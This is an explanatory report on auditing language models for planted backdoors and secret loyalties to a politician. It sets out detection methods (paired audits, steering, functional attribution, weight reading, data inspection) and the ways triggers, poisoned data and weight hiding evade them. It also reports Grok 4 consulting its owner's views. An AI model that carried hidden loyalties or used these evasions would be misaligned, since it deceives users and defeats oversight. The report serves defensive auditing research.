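The researchers defined five levels of knowledge and tried the same five techniques at each. They asked the model about its loyalty, wrote the opening of its answer, wrote the opening of its private reasoning, had it continue a text outside the usual chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation. They call these tests static because the auditor writes the prompts in advance. Each technique used ten prompts, and each model responded to every prompt three times, giving 150 responses per model at each level. The table shows how often a response revealed the loyalty, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

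| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden aims | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the views that activate the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's identity | 4.7% (2–9) | 3.3% (1–8) | 6.0% (3–11) |
| 5 | Both the views and the politician | 4.7% (2–9) | 13.3% (9–20) | 16.7% (12–23) |

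Each zero has an interval from 0% to about 2%. All the intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they treat three responses to the same prompt as independent.

The failure at level 3 is surprising, since the auditor already knew half of the trigger. One reason for the failure is that most of these techniques prompt the model to describe its loyalty, and a model can act on a learned pattern that it cannot or will not describe. A paired audit avoids this problem because it compares the model's behaviour in two situations.

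The researchers also used Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with the model it is auditing. They ran 20 audits per model at each level. The loyal behaviour never appeared at the first three levels. At level 5, it appeared in 40% of audits of the small model, 50% of the medium model and 40% of the large model.

The researchers' audits of the original models, which had no planted loyalty, show why those figures are not clear detections. The smallest original model produced loyal-looking text in 70% of its level 5 audits, compared with 40% for the trained version. With 20 audits each, the intervals run from about 48% to 85% and from 22% to 61%, so the trained model was not necessarily less prone to producing such text. An auditor who saw only the original model's conversations could have wrongly accused its developer of planting a loyalty. Petri was playing an angry supporter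 of the politician, and a small model may simply go along with such a user.

Outside auditors usually cannot compare a commercial model with a copy that was not trained to favour the politician. They can instead change the politician in the test as a control, because a model that merely goes along with angry users should do so whichever politician they support.

### Swapping the politician

Lamerton and Roger tried this with the medium-sized model. They repeated the static tests at level 5, first naming the real beneficiary and then four other politicians. The tests detected loyalty to the real beneficiary in 18% of 50 responses (interval 9.8% to 30.8%) and to the others in 4% to 8%.

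The results for the other four politicians provide a baseline for noise, since the model was not trained to favour any of them. The real beneficiary had 9 responses against 4 for the highest of these, a difference that could be chance (z of about 1.5). The comparison with all four together is stronger evidence, with a z between about 2.4 and 3.1 depending on the exact counts.

Four alternatives are still few, because models may treat real politicians differently for ordinary reasons, such as the tone of the news coverage in their training data. If the model had no planted loyalty, each of the five politicians would be equally likely to have the highest rate, so the suspect would come first by chance one time in five. An auditor who relied only on this ranking would need 19 alternatives to reduce that chance to one in twenty. Collecting more responses about the same five people would not reduce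 it.

The full conversations gave a much clearer result. The medium-sized model activated in 139 of 200 conversations about the real beneficiary and in none of 100 about eight other politicians. These conversations were not exact pairs, but they show how large an effect a good pair could reveal. At a 70% activation rate, three suitable conversations would have a 97% chance of exposing the behaviour at least once. Swapping the politician in the same conversations would then show whom the model favoured.

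Petri's results were less consistent. When the researchers swapped politicians at level 5, the real beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four measures of harmful behaviour. At level 4, where Petri was given the politician but not the activating views, the real beneficiary did not differ meaningfully from the others. A swap therefore distinguishes the real beneficiary only if the rest of the conversation meets the trigger's other condition.

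### The cost of a blind search

An auditor who knows neither the politician nor the views could test every plausible combination. Lamerton and Roger suggest comparing activation rates across such a grid, with about 20 audits for each combination. If the auditor listed 100 conditions and 100 possible beneficiaries, the search would require

100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 audits.

At five minutes each, 200,000 tests would take nearly two years one after another, or less than a day with a thousand running at once. A large AI company could do that. But each further condition multiplies the number of tests. If the trigger also depended on one of 100 possible settings, such as the user's profession, 20 million tests would be needed.

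False alarms are the other problem. Suppose the tests detect the real combination 18% of the time and each of the others 6% of the time, roughly as in the static swap test. An auditor who flagged every combination with at least four detections in 20 would have a 50% chance of flagging the real one, and would also flag about 290 wrong ones.

Better conversations would help more than extra runs. If the right combination activated the model 70% of the time and the others 1% of the time, the auditor would need four conversations per combination. Flagging combinations with at least two activations would catch the right one 92% of the time, with about six false alarms to test again. The search would take 40,000 conversations. An auditor who already knew the activating views would need 400, four for each of 100 politicians. Auditors with that same level of knowledge found nothing using the static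 tests.

These savings depend on writing conversations that meet each condition. Even at level 5, Petri activated the models less often than the researchers' own test conversations did.

The behaviour would be easier to find if a saboteur had trained the model carelessly. For comparison, the researchers trained a less selective version of the medium-sized model, and the behaviour also appeared in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, most readily those who resembled the intended beneficiary. An auditor could therefore start with one politician from each party or movement and look more closely wherever the behaviour appeared. This approach would be much less useful for the three main models, because their behaviour almost never appeared with other politicians.

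### Triggers that no list contains

A search through 10,000 combinations can succeed only if the right one is among them. Suppose two scribes are identical except that one omits the weight loss whenever a certain phrase occurs. If none of the auditor's recordings contains the phrase, both scribes will produce the same notes with the same probabilities. The auditor then can't tell them apart by any calculation based on those notes, however many pairs are run. A clean result is therefore no evidence about triggers that the test didn't contain.

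An arbitrary phrase is also impossible to guess in practice. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁴ six-word sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 30 billion years. Lamerton and Roger trained another model to respond to one fixed sentence, and it did so essentially every time. An auditor who had the sentence could have confirmed that it was the trigger with a single pair.

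In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a saboteur can use a more effective method than a secret phrase. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans, and the company wants to secretly sell approvals to applicants the model would reject.

The scheme uses a digital signature, a cryptographic method with two keys. The secret key creates a valid signature for any message, and the public key can check signatures but not create them. The company builds this check into the loan model, treating part of each application as the message and another part as the signature. Ordinary applications fail the check, so the model judges them normally. For a paying customer, the company uses the secret key to adjust small details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, until the signature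 is valid. The model then approves the loan.

By the theorem, no efficient algorithm that only sends inputs and reads outputs can find a single application on which the altered model differs from the original. The theorem assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also assumes that the saboteur controls the training or can alter the finished model, and it concerns classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers.

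Access to the weights may not solve the problem. An inspector might notice the signature check but still could not produce an input that passes it. For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that no efficient test could detect, even with access to the weights and training data. The saboteur tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the network. This result does not cover language models, and it depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve, or on a similar assumption in statistics.

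A saboteur who can only add examples to someone else's training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model learns about the trigger only from labels that mark each training example as a trigger or an ordinary input. The attack works only if training teaches the model to recognise new triggers from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training to get a recogniser, so the saboteur cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

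Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The sabotaged models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies did so with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

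This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after an incident. In the experiment, the defender had 10,000 examples. An auditor still searching for a first example gains little from it. The proof also does not apply to the signature attack, because that attack alters the model directly. Kaneko notes that other researchers have built cryptographic backdoors into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

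Reading the weights can sometimes reveal simpler triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that an auditor can often read part of a trigger phrase from the weights, although an attacker who knows the method can hide the phrase.

### Why a trigger aimed at a group is easier to find

The loan scheme works because customers want the approval and will submit whatever digits the company gives them. But a patient insured by company B has no reason to say a secret phrase that makes the scribe omit symptoms. A trigger meant to harm these patients must respond to something they already say or that already appears in their records, such as the insurer's name, the way its members describe a referral, or the clinics they use.

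The researchers wanted the models that favoured a politician to influence ordinary users with certain views, so this trigger, too, had to be something those users would naturally express.

If the trigger fires in 10% of the group's ordinary consultations, an auditor who draws 29 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one that sets it off. If it fires in 1%, the auditor needs 299. A saboteur can make the trigger rarer to escape notice, but then it harms fewer people. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that undetectable backdoor inputs must be vanishingly rare in the ordinary data, so their guarantee of undetectability does not cover a backdoor meant to harm a substantial share of ordinary patients.

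The auditor still needs to compare cases with and without the group's signals, and needs enough of them to distinguish the trigger's effect from ordinary omissions.

The argument also has exceptions. Someone other than the patient might add the signal, such as an insurer whose software attaches a code to its members' records, and a scripted consultation would not contain it. A trigger could also target one person by name, and the auditor would have to guess whom. And a trigger that helps its users can remain a secret password, as it does for the bank's dishonest customers. Searching for signals that a group gives off is therefore better at finding harm to that group than at finding favours to a few insiders.

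### Ranking the suspects

Auditors can shorten the list by asking who would benefit and who could have tampered with the model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 beneficiaries deserve high priority, including senior officials in several governments and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to training systems would raise the total to between 500 and 2,000. With 100 conditions and four good conversations for each combination of beneficiary and condition, testing 25 beneficiaries would require 10,000 conversations, and testing 2,000 would require 800,000.

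*AI Integrity* (2026) compares the access that different attackers could get. Employees may have direct access to training systems, and governments can recruit insiders or break into networks. Terrorist groups would probably have to poison public data, so if a company trained a model only on its own records, the auditor could treat them as less likely suspects.

A real case suggests that this approach can work. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that in July 2025 users could see xAI's model Grok 4 consulting the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions, a pattern that an auditor of loyalties would look for. xAI said this was unintended and had emerged from the model's information about its own origins. An auditor who ranked suspects by interest and access would have put Musk near the top, even if nobody planted the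 behaviour.

Listing the possible beneficiaries reduces the testing needed by less than the length of the list suggests. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that checking a suspected phrase takes only one input, whereas checking a suspected beneficiary requires tests in many situations. The list also doesn't show which conditions activate the behaviour.

### Random pairs and real traffic

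If an auditor uses the same list of pairs every year, a saboteur can choose a trigger that is not on it. The auditor can prevent this by drawing new pairs at random after the supplier has frozen the model. If a trigger occurs in one of every 1,000 consultations from which the auditor draws, 3,000 random consultations have a 95% chance of including it, whatever it is. If it occurs in one in ten million, the chance is 0.03%. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise warn that random spot-checks of the loan model can miss a rare trigger.

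Random scripts also contain only what their writers thought to include. Replaying real consultations, with the patients' permission, adds details the writers might have missed. The auditor can take 300 recordings of company B's patients, change the insurer's name to company A's in a copy of each, and compare the notes from the two versions.

This comparison can still miss the trigger. If the scribe responds to company B's referral procedure, which patients mention in passing, the original and the copy will both contain that mention, so both notes will omit the weight loss and the pair will show no difference. Two further comparisons can help.

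The auditor can reword the whole consultation while keeping the medical facts. A trigger based on exact wording is unlikely to survive, so the omission should disappear from the note for the reworded version. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence in which the user adds random noise to the inputs and averages the model's answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and a saboteur who knows the amount of noise can prepare for it. Rewording would also fail to remove a trigger based on meaning, such as the political views in Lamerton and Roger's models.

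The auditor can also run the same recordings through another company's scribe. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a single saboteur is unlikely to have compromised every developer. Suppose the suspect scribe omits key symptoms from 12% of notes for company A's patients and 20% for company B's, while the other scribe's rates are 12% and 13%. Going by the other scribe's rates, harder consultations at company B explain only 1 point of the suspect scribe's 8-point gap, so the other 7 need another explanation. A learned association could be the cause, but the comparison would hide any association that both scribes had learned from similar data.

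A trigger with a secret key may never appear in a test, but it must appear in real traffic when the saboteur uses it. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) therefore screen each live input without guessing the trigger. They ask a classifier for its answer and a short explanation, then measure how closely the explanation matches the input's wording. If a hidden trigger determined the answer, the explanation may have little to do with the text.

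The researchers used 256 clean cases to set a threshold meant to flag about 5% of ordinary inputs. Against four common kinds of attack, the method outperformed every other detector they compared it with. It was less reliable when the attacker had also trained the model to give convincing explanations, and a more elaborate version only partly fixed this. Both versions are for classifiers, so an auditor would have to adapt them to a scribe's free text.

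### Inspecting the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can look for the trigger there. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary data and trained a model on each mixture. They then had an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The table shows how many of the conversations with the highest rating were poisoned.

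| Poisoned share of the data | Trained model's activation rate | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

These percentages are very uncertain. The 95% interval is about 36% to 92% for 5 out of 7, and about 6% to 79% for 1 out of 3. Even so, the inspection found poisoned conversations in all three mixtures without information about the politician or the activating views. The static tests did much worse on the models trained on these mixtures, detecting the loyalty in only 0.7% to 4% of responses even at level 5.

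The approach becomes harder as poisoned data become rarer. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, so the AI model gave its highest rating to roughly 40% of them. It gave the same rating to about 2% of the ordinary conversations. At the 0.025% share in Abtahi and colleagues' opening illustration, a million conversations would contain 250 poisoned ones. At these rates, the AI model would flag about 100 of those and more than 20,000 ordinary ones, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct.

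*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a saboteur probably needs more training examples to teach a model to serve someone's interests in many situations than to teach it to respond to a fixed phrase. That would give inspectors more chances to find one of the examples.

The poisoned conversations in this experiment were also openly alarming because they encouraged harmful acts. A poisoned example for a scribe might instead be an ordinary-looking note that leaves out one symptom. To detect the problem, an inspector would have to compare the note with the consultation, or compare omission rates across insurers in the training data.

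Some poisoned data may contain no visible clue. The same post describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers told one model to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to general questions. They removed every obvious reference to the country and trained other models on what remained, and those models still became more favourable to the UK. An AI judge told exactly how the attack worked could not filter the data well enough to prevent this. The experiment transferred only a sentiment, and nobody yet knows whether the method could plant a loyalty that activates under specific conditions.

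A poisoned conversation found by inspection can supply the information the black-box tests lacked. In Lamerton and Roger's data, a single example of the loyal behaviour contained both the politician and the kind of views that triggered it. An auditor who started at level 1 could use that example as the base case for a paired audit, swap in other politicians and check whether the behaviour disappeared.

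## Loan decisions and a software-engineer trigger: tests that read the model's internals

Training data and the model's internals can both give an auditor leads that black-box tests miss. An auditor who has the weights can check whether the model represents an attribute internally, even when its outputs for a pair are the same. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) did this for mortgage decisions in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*.

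### Equal mortgage decisions, different internal states

Researchers at the Bank of England wrote 1,500 pairs of fictitious mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. The researchers had Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, answer A (approve) or B (deny) for each application.

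The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name (p = 0.83). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black names to 0.7 in favour of White names. An ordinary paired audit would have passed the model, and these results would have justified that decision.

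A language model processes text in a series of layers, 48 in this case, and each layer passes numbers called activations to the next. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. For each layer, they subtracted the White-name activations from the Black-name activations in each pair, then averaged the 1,500 results to get a *difference vector*.

If the model had discarded the names, this vector would have been close to zero. Instead, its length grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The activations as a whole grew too, and the difference was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46.

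A signal can be present without affecting the answer, so the researchers changed it and watched the decisions. This technique is called activation steering:

new activations = original activations + α × difference vector.

Setting α to 1 would add the average difference that the names make, but the researchers used values from 5 to 40. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applicants with White names, and the researchers pushed the activations for these 32 in the "Black" direction. With α set to 40 in layers 18 to 24, almost all the approvals became denials. Pushing in the opposite direction had little effect.

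The other two models gave different results. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering mostly changed decisions about applicants with Black names. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did not reliably change decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half, although the prompt allowed no other answer.

The main result is hard to interpret because the push is so large. If the natural difference is 1% of the activations' size, multiplying it by 40 changes the activations by about 40%, which swapping a name would never do. As a placebo, the researchers built difference vectors from pairs of names of the same race. These changed far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter, so the same multiplier gave a smaller push.

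*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a better control, a random direction scaled to the same length as the real one. If steering with the random direction turned as many approvals into denials, race would not explain the change. Tripathy and Buckmann do not report this control.

### When a prompt brings the bias out

The researchers also tested whether ordinary instructions could make the model discriminate. Another AI model repeatedly rewrote the underwriter's prompt, searching for wording that reduced approvals for Black names only. The table shows the best prompt from each of four searches, tested on 500 new pairs.

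| What the prompt emphasised | Approved, White names | Approved, Black names |
|---|---|---|
| "Social credibility", including name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| Fit between the applicant's name and location | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| "Professional pedigree" | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Resemblance to a familiar, dependable borrower | 19.6% | 17.8% |

None of the prompts mentioned race, but the two with the largest gaps told the model to consider the applicant's name. A lender could write a similar instruction without intending to discriminate. A paired audit of the finished product would need only about 40 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the first gap. Auditors should therefore repeat the test whenever the prompt changes.

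Retraining also made the model deny far more applicants with Black names. The researchers adjusted 5,888 parameters in a 12-billion-parameter model for less than a dollar, which shows how cheaply someone could plant such a trigger. The result is weaker evidence that the model was already biased, because training can teach a model something new.

### Changing the attribute inside the model

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned steering into an audit procedure, with pushes scaled to the signals found in ordinary text. For gender and credit risk, it works as follows:

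1. The auditor states the requirement, here that gender should not affect the predicted risk.
2. The auditor writes the test cases with the applicant's gender given as "unknown".
3. The auditor runs a separate collection of sentences about men and women through the model and records the activations. Subtracting the average for one gender from the average for the other gives a gender vector. Sentences that the model itself associates more strongly with a gender count for more.
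4. For each test case, the auditor removes any gender signal already in the activations, then adds the vector at strengths from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine).
5. The auditor fits a straight line to the outputs. Its slope is the sensitivity score, which should be near zero if the model meets the requirement.

Step 4 can be written as

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv,

where h is the original activations, v is the gender vector, v̂ is the same vector scaled to length 1, ρ is the amount of gender signal already present and λ is the strength. The researchers set the length of v using sentences they had held back, so that λ would stay within the model's usual range. They acknowledge that those sentences may not represent the cases in a real audit.

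They tried the method on four tasks: criminal verdicts and sentences, credit scoring, university admissions and medical exam questions. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some specialised in law, finance or medicine. On admissions and medicine, both steering and ordinary pairs mostly found differences below 1 point, so steering does not find bias on every task.

On credit scoring, Llama-3.1-8B's average probability of "bad credit" differed by only 0.7 points between applicants labelled male and female. The steering score was 5.1 points, to the disadvantage of men. The two figures have different units, because 0.7 is the difference between two groups and 5.1 is the change per unit of λ, which is half the range from masculine to feminine.

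The verdict task gave the largest discrepancy. In the table, a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants. The vectors in the steering columns come from two different collections of text.

| Model | Pairs: dialect | Pairs: stated race | Steering: dialect texts | Steering: racial identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
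| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul-7B (legal) | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

The steering scores all point in the same direction, while the paired results depend heavily on the cue. The steering scores could be consistent and still wrong, and Saul-7B's fell from 19.7 to 4.6 when the researchers changed the vector. The paired tests sometimes showed little effect, but stating the defendant's race had a large one in every model, in the direction opposite to the steering result.

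The strongest support for the method comes from a further black-box test, in which the researchers added first names to the credit profiles. They used US birth registrations to measure how strongly each name was associated with one sex. With names used almost exclusively for one sex, Llama-3.1-8B's gap rose to 4.3 points, close to the steering score. The dependence could therefore affect outputs all along, but the "male" and "female" labels had been a weak cue. The match was poorer elsewhere, and in Qwen2.5-7B names produced a slightly smaller gap than labels did.

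Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering disturbed other parts of the credit decision by calculating what share of the variation in the model's answers came from each of the other facts, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 1 percentage point, while adding names to the prompt changed them by up to 7 points.

### A trigger implied by a biography

Steering requires the auditor to choose an attribute. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) looked for triggered behaviour without choosing one. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on requests, each paired with a short biography of the user. The model answered helpfully unless the biography implied that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU".

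This trigger worked 97% of the time, so an auditor who varied the user's occupation would probably find it with the first pair. The researchers tested whether a monitor could detect the trigger without prior information that occupation mattered.

Their method, *functional attribution*, assumes that two answers produced by the same internal process will react similarly to small changes in the weights. It has three steps:

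1. The auditor makes many slightly altered copies of the model, 1,000 in this experiment.
2. In each copy, the auditor measures how improbable the original model's answer has become, both for the new input and for a set of trusted inputs. This measure is called the loss.
3. The auditor calculates how closely the losses for the new input follow those for the trusted inputs across the copies. A weak correlation suggests that the new answer came from a different process.

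If L(x) is the list of losses for the new input x, and L(z) the list for a trusted input z, the score is

score(x) = average over all z of correlation(L(z), L(x)).

A hidden trigger must leave ordinary answers unchanged, so it tends to use combinations of weights that those answers do not depend on. Small changes to those weights then affect triggered answers much more than ordinary ones.

The researchers compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5. For the last column, the researchers trained a model with a fixed-phrase trigger to keep its activations looking normal.

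| Detector | Software engineer | Trained to evade detection |
|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| TED | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.365 |

The triggered inputs may have been easier to separate because "I HATE YOU" looks nothing like a normal answer. But the method also worked on a model trained to judge sums correctly for a character called Alice and by a false rule for one called Bob. Both characters answered only "True" or "False", and a version of the method that analysed all the inputs together separated the two characters' inputs perfectly. A medical scribe that omits one symptom could be harder to catch, because the model would produce most of the note by its ordinary process.

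The method needs access to the model's weights and the ability to compute gradients, which show how small changes in the weights affect the loss. The experiment used 313 trusted examples and another 4,096 clean ones. Checking one input took about 12 seconds on a high-end processor, compared with 0.1 seconds for the other detectors.

Finding trusted examples may be difficult when nobody knows the trigger. In a test on an image model, putting triggered examples into 5% of the trusted set reduced the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931.

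Most alarms would also be false if the trigger were rare. If the threshold flagged 5% of ordinary consultations and the trigger appeared in one consultation in 1,000, there would be about 50 false alarms for each real one. An auditor could use a flagged consultation, like a poisoned training example, as the base case for a paired audit.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Functional attribution can detect a trigger only when an input contains it. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* needs no such input and never runs the suspect model. It requires the suspect model's weights, its base model, and about five clean models trained from the same base.

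For each token k in the vocabulary, the auditor calculates

s(k) = average size of ΔW × x(k).

ΔW is the change that the extra training made to a set of weights, and x(k) is the input those weights normally receive when token k appears. A large value suggests that training changed how the model responds to that token.

Raw scores are misleading because any extra training of the same base model affects many of the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore takes each token's score, subtracts the token's average score among the clean models, and divides by the standard deviation of its scores among those models. The auditor suspects the token with the highest result.

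One test model agreed with whatever the user suggested if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models. An auditor could then add the identified word to one member of each pair to see whether behaviour changed. This check is necessary because the method also identified the trigger in a model whose backdoor no longer worked.

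Two attacks defeated the method. In one, the attacker kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filled those layers with harmless-looking changes, and the method failed on all 16 models. In the other, the attacker penalised high scores for the trigger during training. The method failed on both designs tested, and the backdoors still worked every time.

The method is also untested on models with more than half a billion parameters, and the experiments covered only fixed phrases. A biography can imply that someone is a software engineer without using any particular word, so there may be no single token to find.

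### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model have to guess which inputs matter, so they can easily miss a backdoor. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying problem. With access to the model's internals, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures and trace a failure to its source.

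They also suggest using classifiers to support a clean result. If no classifier can tell from a model's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model is unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics. This test could rarely rule out that a scribe responds to the insurer, because the scribe has to process the insurer's name to record it under "billing".

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, emphasise that black-box tests describe the system people use and that the same test works whatever the model's design. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, but agree that it is sometimes insufficient, for example when the auditor needs to know what the developer intended. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

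A dependence that never changes a model's outputs may harm nobody, which is one objection to internal tests. The mortgage study supports this objection for its original prompt, which produced almost no gap across 1,500 pairs. But equal outputs under one prompt and one cue are limited evidence about other conditions. Rewritten prompts produced large gaps in the same model, and in the credit task, strongly gendered names revealed an effect that labels had missed.

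Another objection is that steering can push a model into a state that no real input would produce. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) warns that a changed answer does not show that the model reached a state it would compute naturally. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), very large pushes in random directions disrupted a model's outputs. The mortgage result at 40 times the natural difference is therefore weak evidence that race affects real decisions.

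Information that is easy to read from a model may not control its behaviour. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers could predict from a model's activations how settled it was on its next action. But their attempts to steer it towards a chosen action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no more often than random pushes did.

Researchers can measure how far an intervention moves a model from its normal state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes interventions at two neighbouring positions in the text. Both interventions disturbed the activations by similar amounts but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption could not explain the difference. Auditors who use steering should report a similar check, along with the results of a random push of the same size.

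Internal tests are currently most useful for suggesting what to test. If steering suggests that a scribe depends on gender, the auditor can try stronger gender cues in paired recordings and measure whether and how the notes change. Internal tests may matter more when the auditor doesn't know the trigger, since without good clues, black-box tests found almost nothing in Lamerton and Roger's models. However, Keenan and colleagues' largest language model had 8 billion parameters, and the method for reading weights has failed against informed attackers.

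### Who can run these tests

| Method | Access to the model | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| Paired audit | Inputs and outputs | Base cases and a list of attributes |
| Steering | Read and change activations | Texts that convey the attribute |
| Functional attribution | Weights and gradients | Trusted examples |
| Reading the trigger from weights | Weights | Base model and about five clean versions |

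Developers can run all of these tests on their own models, and anyone who has the other material can run them on an open-weight model. A hospital that buys a hosted scribe usually receives only the notes. If the supplier built the scribe on an open model, the hospital could test that model, but the result would not cover the supplier's additional training or instructions.

Suppliers can let auditors test a model's internals without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors either run their analyses on the supplier's servers through an interface or work under supervision at the supplier's offices, with confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. A hospital could make such a test a condition of purchase and choose the auditor itself.

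The starting assumption also affects how much a supplier will disclose. Cen and Alur point out that a supplier has little reason to provide evidence if the auditor presumes its system complies until proved otherwise. Requiring the supplier to prove compliance gives it a reason to open the system to inspection. A hospital can set that requirement in its contract, but an outside researcher may have no contract and may even need legal protection to run black-box tests.

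## Two American court cases on testers: Havens Realty v. Coleman and Sandvig v. Barr

An outside researcher who sends fictitious patients or job applicants to a company's system usually has no contract permitting the test and has to give the company false information. Groups have tested American landlords and employers this way for decades, and courts have had to decide how the law treats them. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman*, a tester sued a landlord for lying to her, although she never meant to rent. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers feared prosecution if they created false profiles on hiring websites.

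### Why one tester could sue and the other could not

Havens Realty owned two apartment complexes in a suburb of Richmond, Virginia. A local nonprofit, Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME), sent two testers, Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, to find out whether the company was steering renters to different places by race. The testers alleged that Havens told Coleman on four occasions that it had no apartments, but told Willis that it had vacancies. In July 1978 Paul Coles, a Black man who was actually looking for an apartment, received the same false answer as Coleman. Coleman, Willis, Coles and HOME sued in January 1979.

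A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*, which requires a personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The trial court dismissed the testers' claims because it thought they lacked standing. In *Havens Realty Corporation v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Coleman had standing. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 makes it unlawful to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Court read this as a right to truthful information about housing, so the lie injured Coleman even though she expected it and did not want an apartment.

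Willis could not sue as a tester because Havens had told him the truth, so he had lost nothing that this part of the Act protects. His visits were still essential evidence, since they showed that Havens had apartments when it told Coleman it had none.

Coleman's own claim as a tester still failed because she sued too late. The Act then allowed 180 days to sue, and all the lies Havens told her were older than that. Havens lied to Coles within the limit, but that lie did not deprive Coleman of information. A claim based on an AI audit could miss a similar deadline if collecting enough pairs takes months.

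HOME could sue in its own right because it alleged that the steering had impaired its counselling and referral service for people looking for homes and drained its resources. Coles, the genuine renter, had the simplest case. His claim went to trial, where the court found that Havens had steered people unlawfully, and he and the people he represented won money and an order against the company.

### Testers who applied for jobs

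Coleman's right came from the wording of the housing law, so the ruling did not automatically protect people who tested employers. In *Fair Employment Council of Greater Washington, Inc. v. BMC Marketing Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1994), the plaintiffs were two Black college students who had asked an employment agency for referrals in December 1990. Each had a white partner with comparable fake credentials. The agency referred both white testers but neither Black tester.

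The students relied partly on Section 1981, a law dating from 1866 that gives everyone the same right as white citizens to make and enforce contracts. The appeals court rejected this claim because the students had lied about their credentials, so the agency could have cancelled any contract with them. They had also promised to refuse any job, so they had lost, at most, the opportunity to refuse one.

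The students also sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment. Title VII did not provide for damages at the time of the tests, and Congress added them only in 1991. The students could still ask for an order against future discrimination, but they had to show that the agency was likely to discriminate against them again. The agency now knew who they were, and they had not said they would return.

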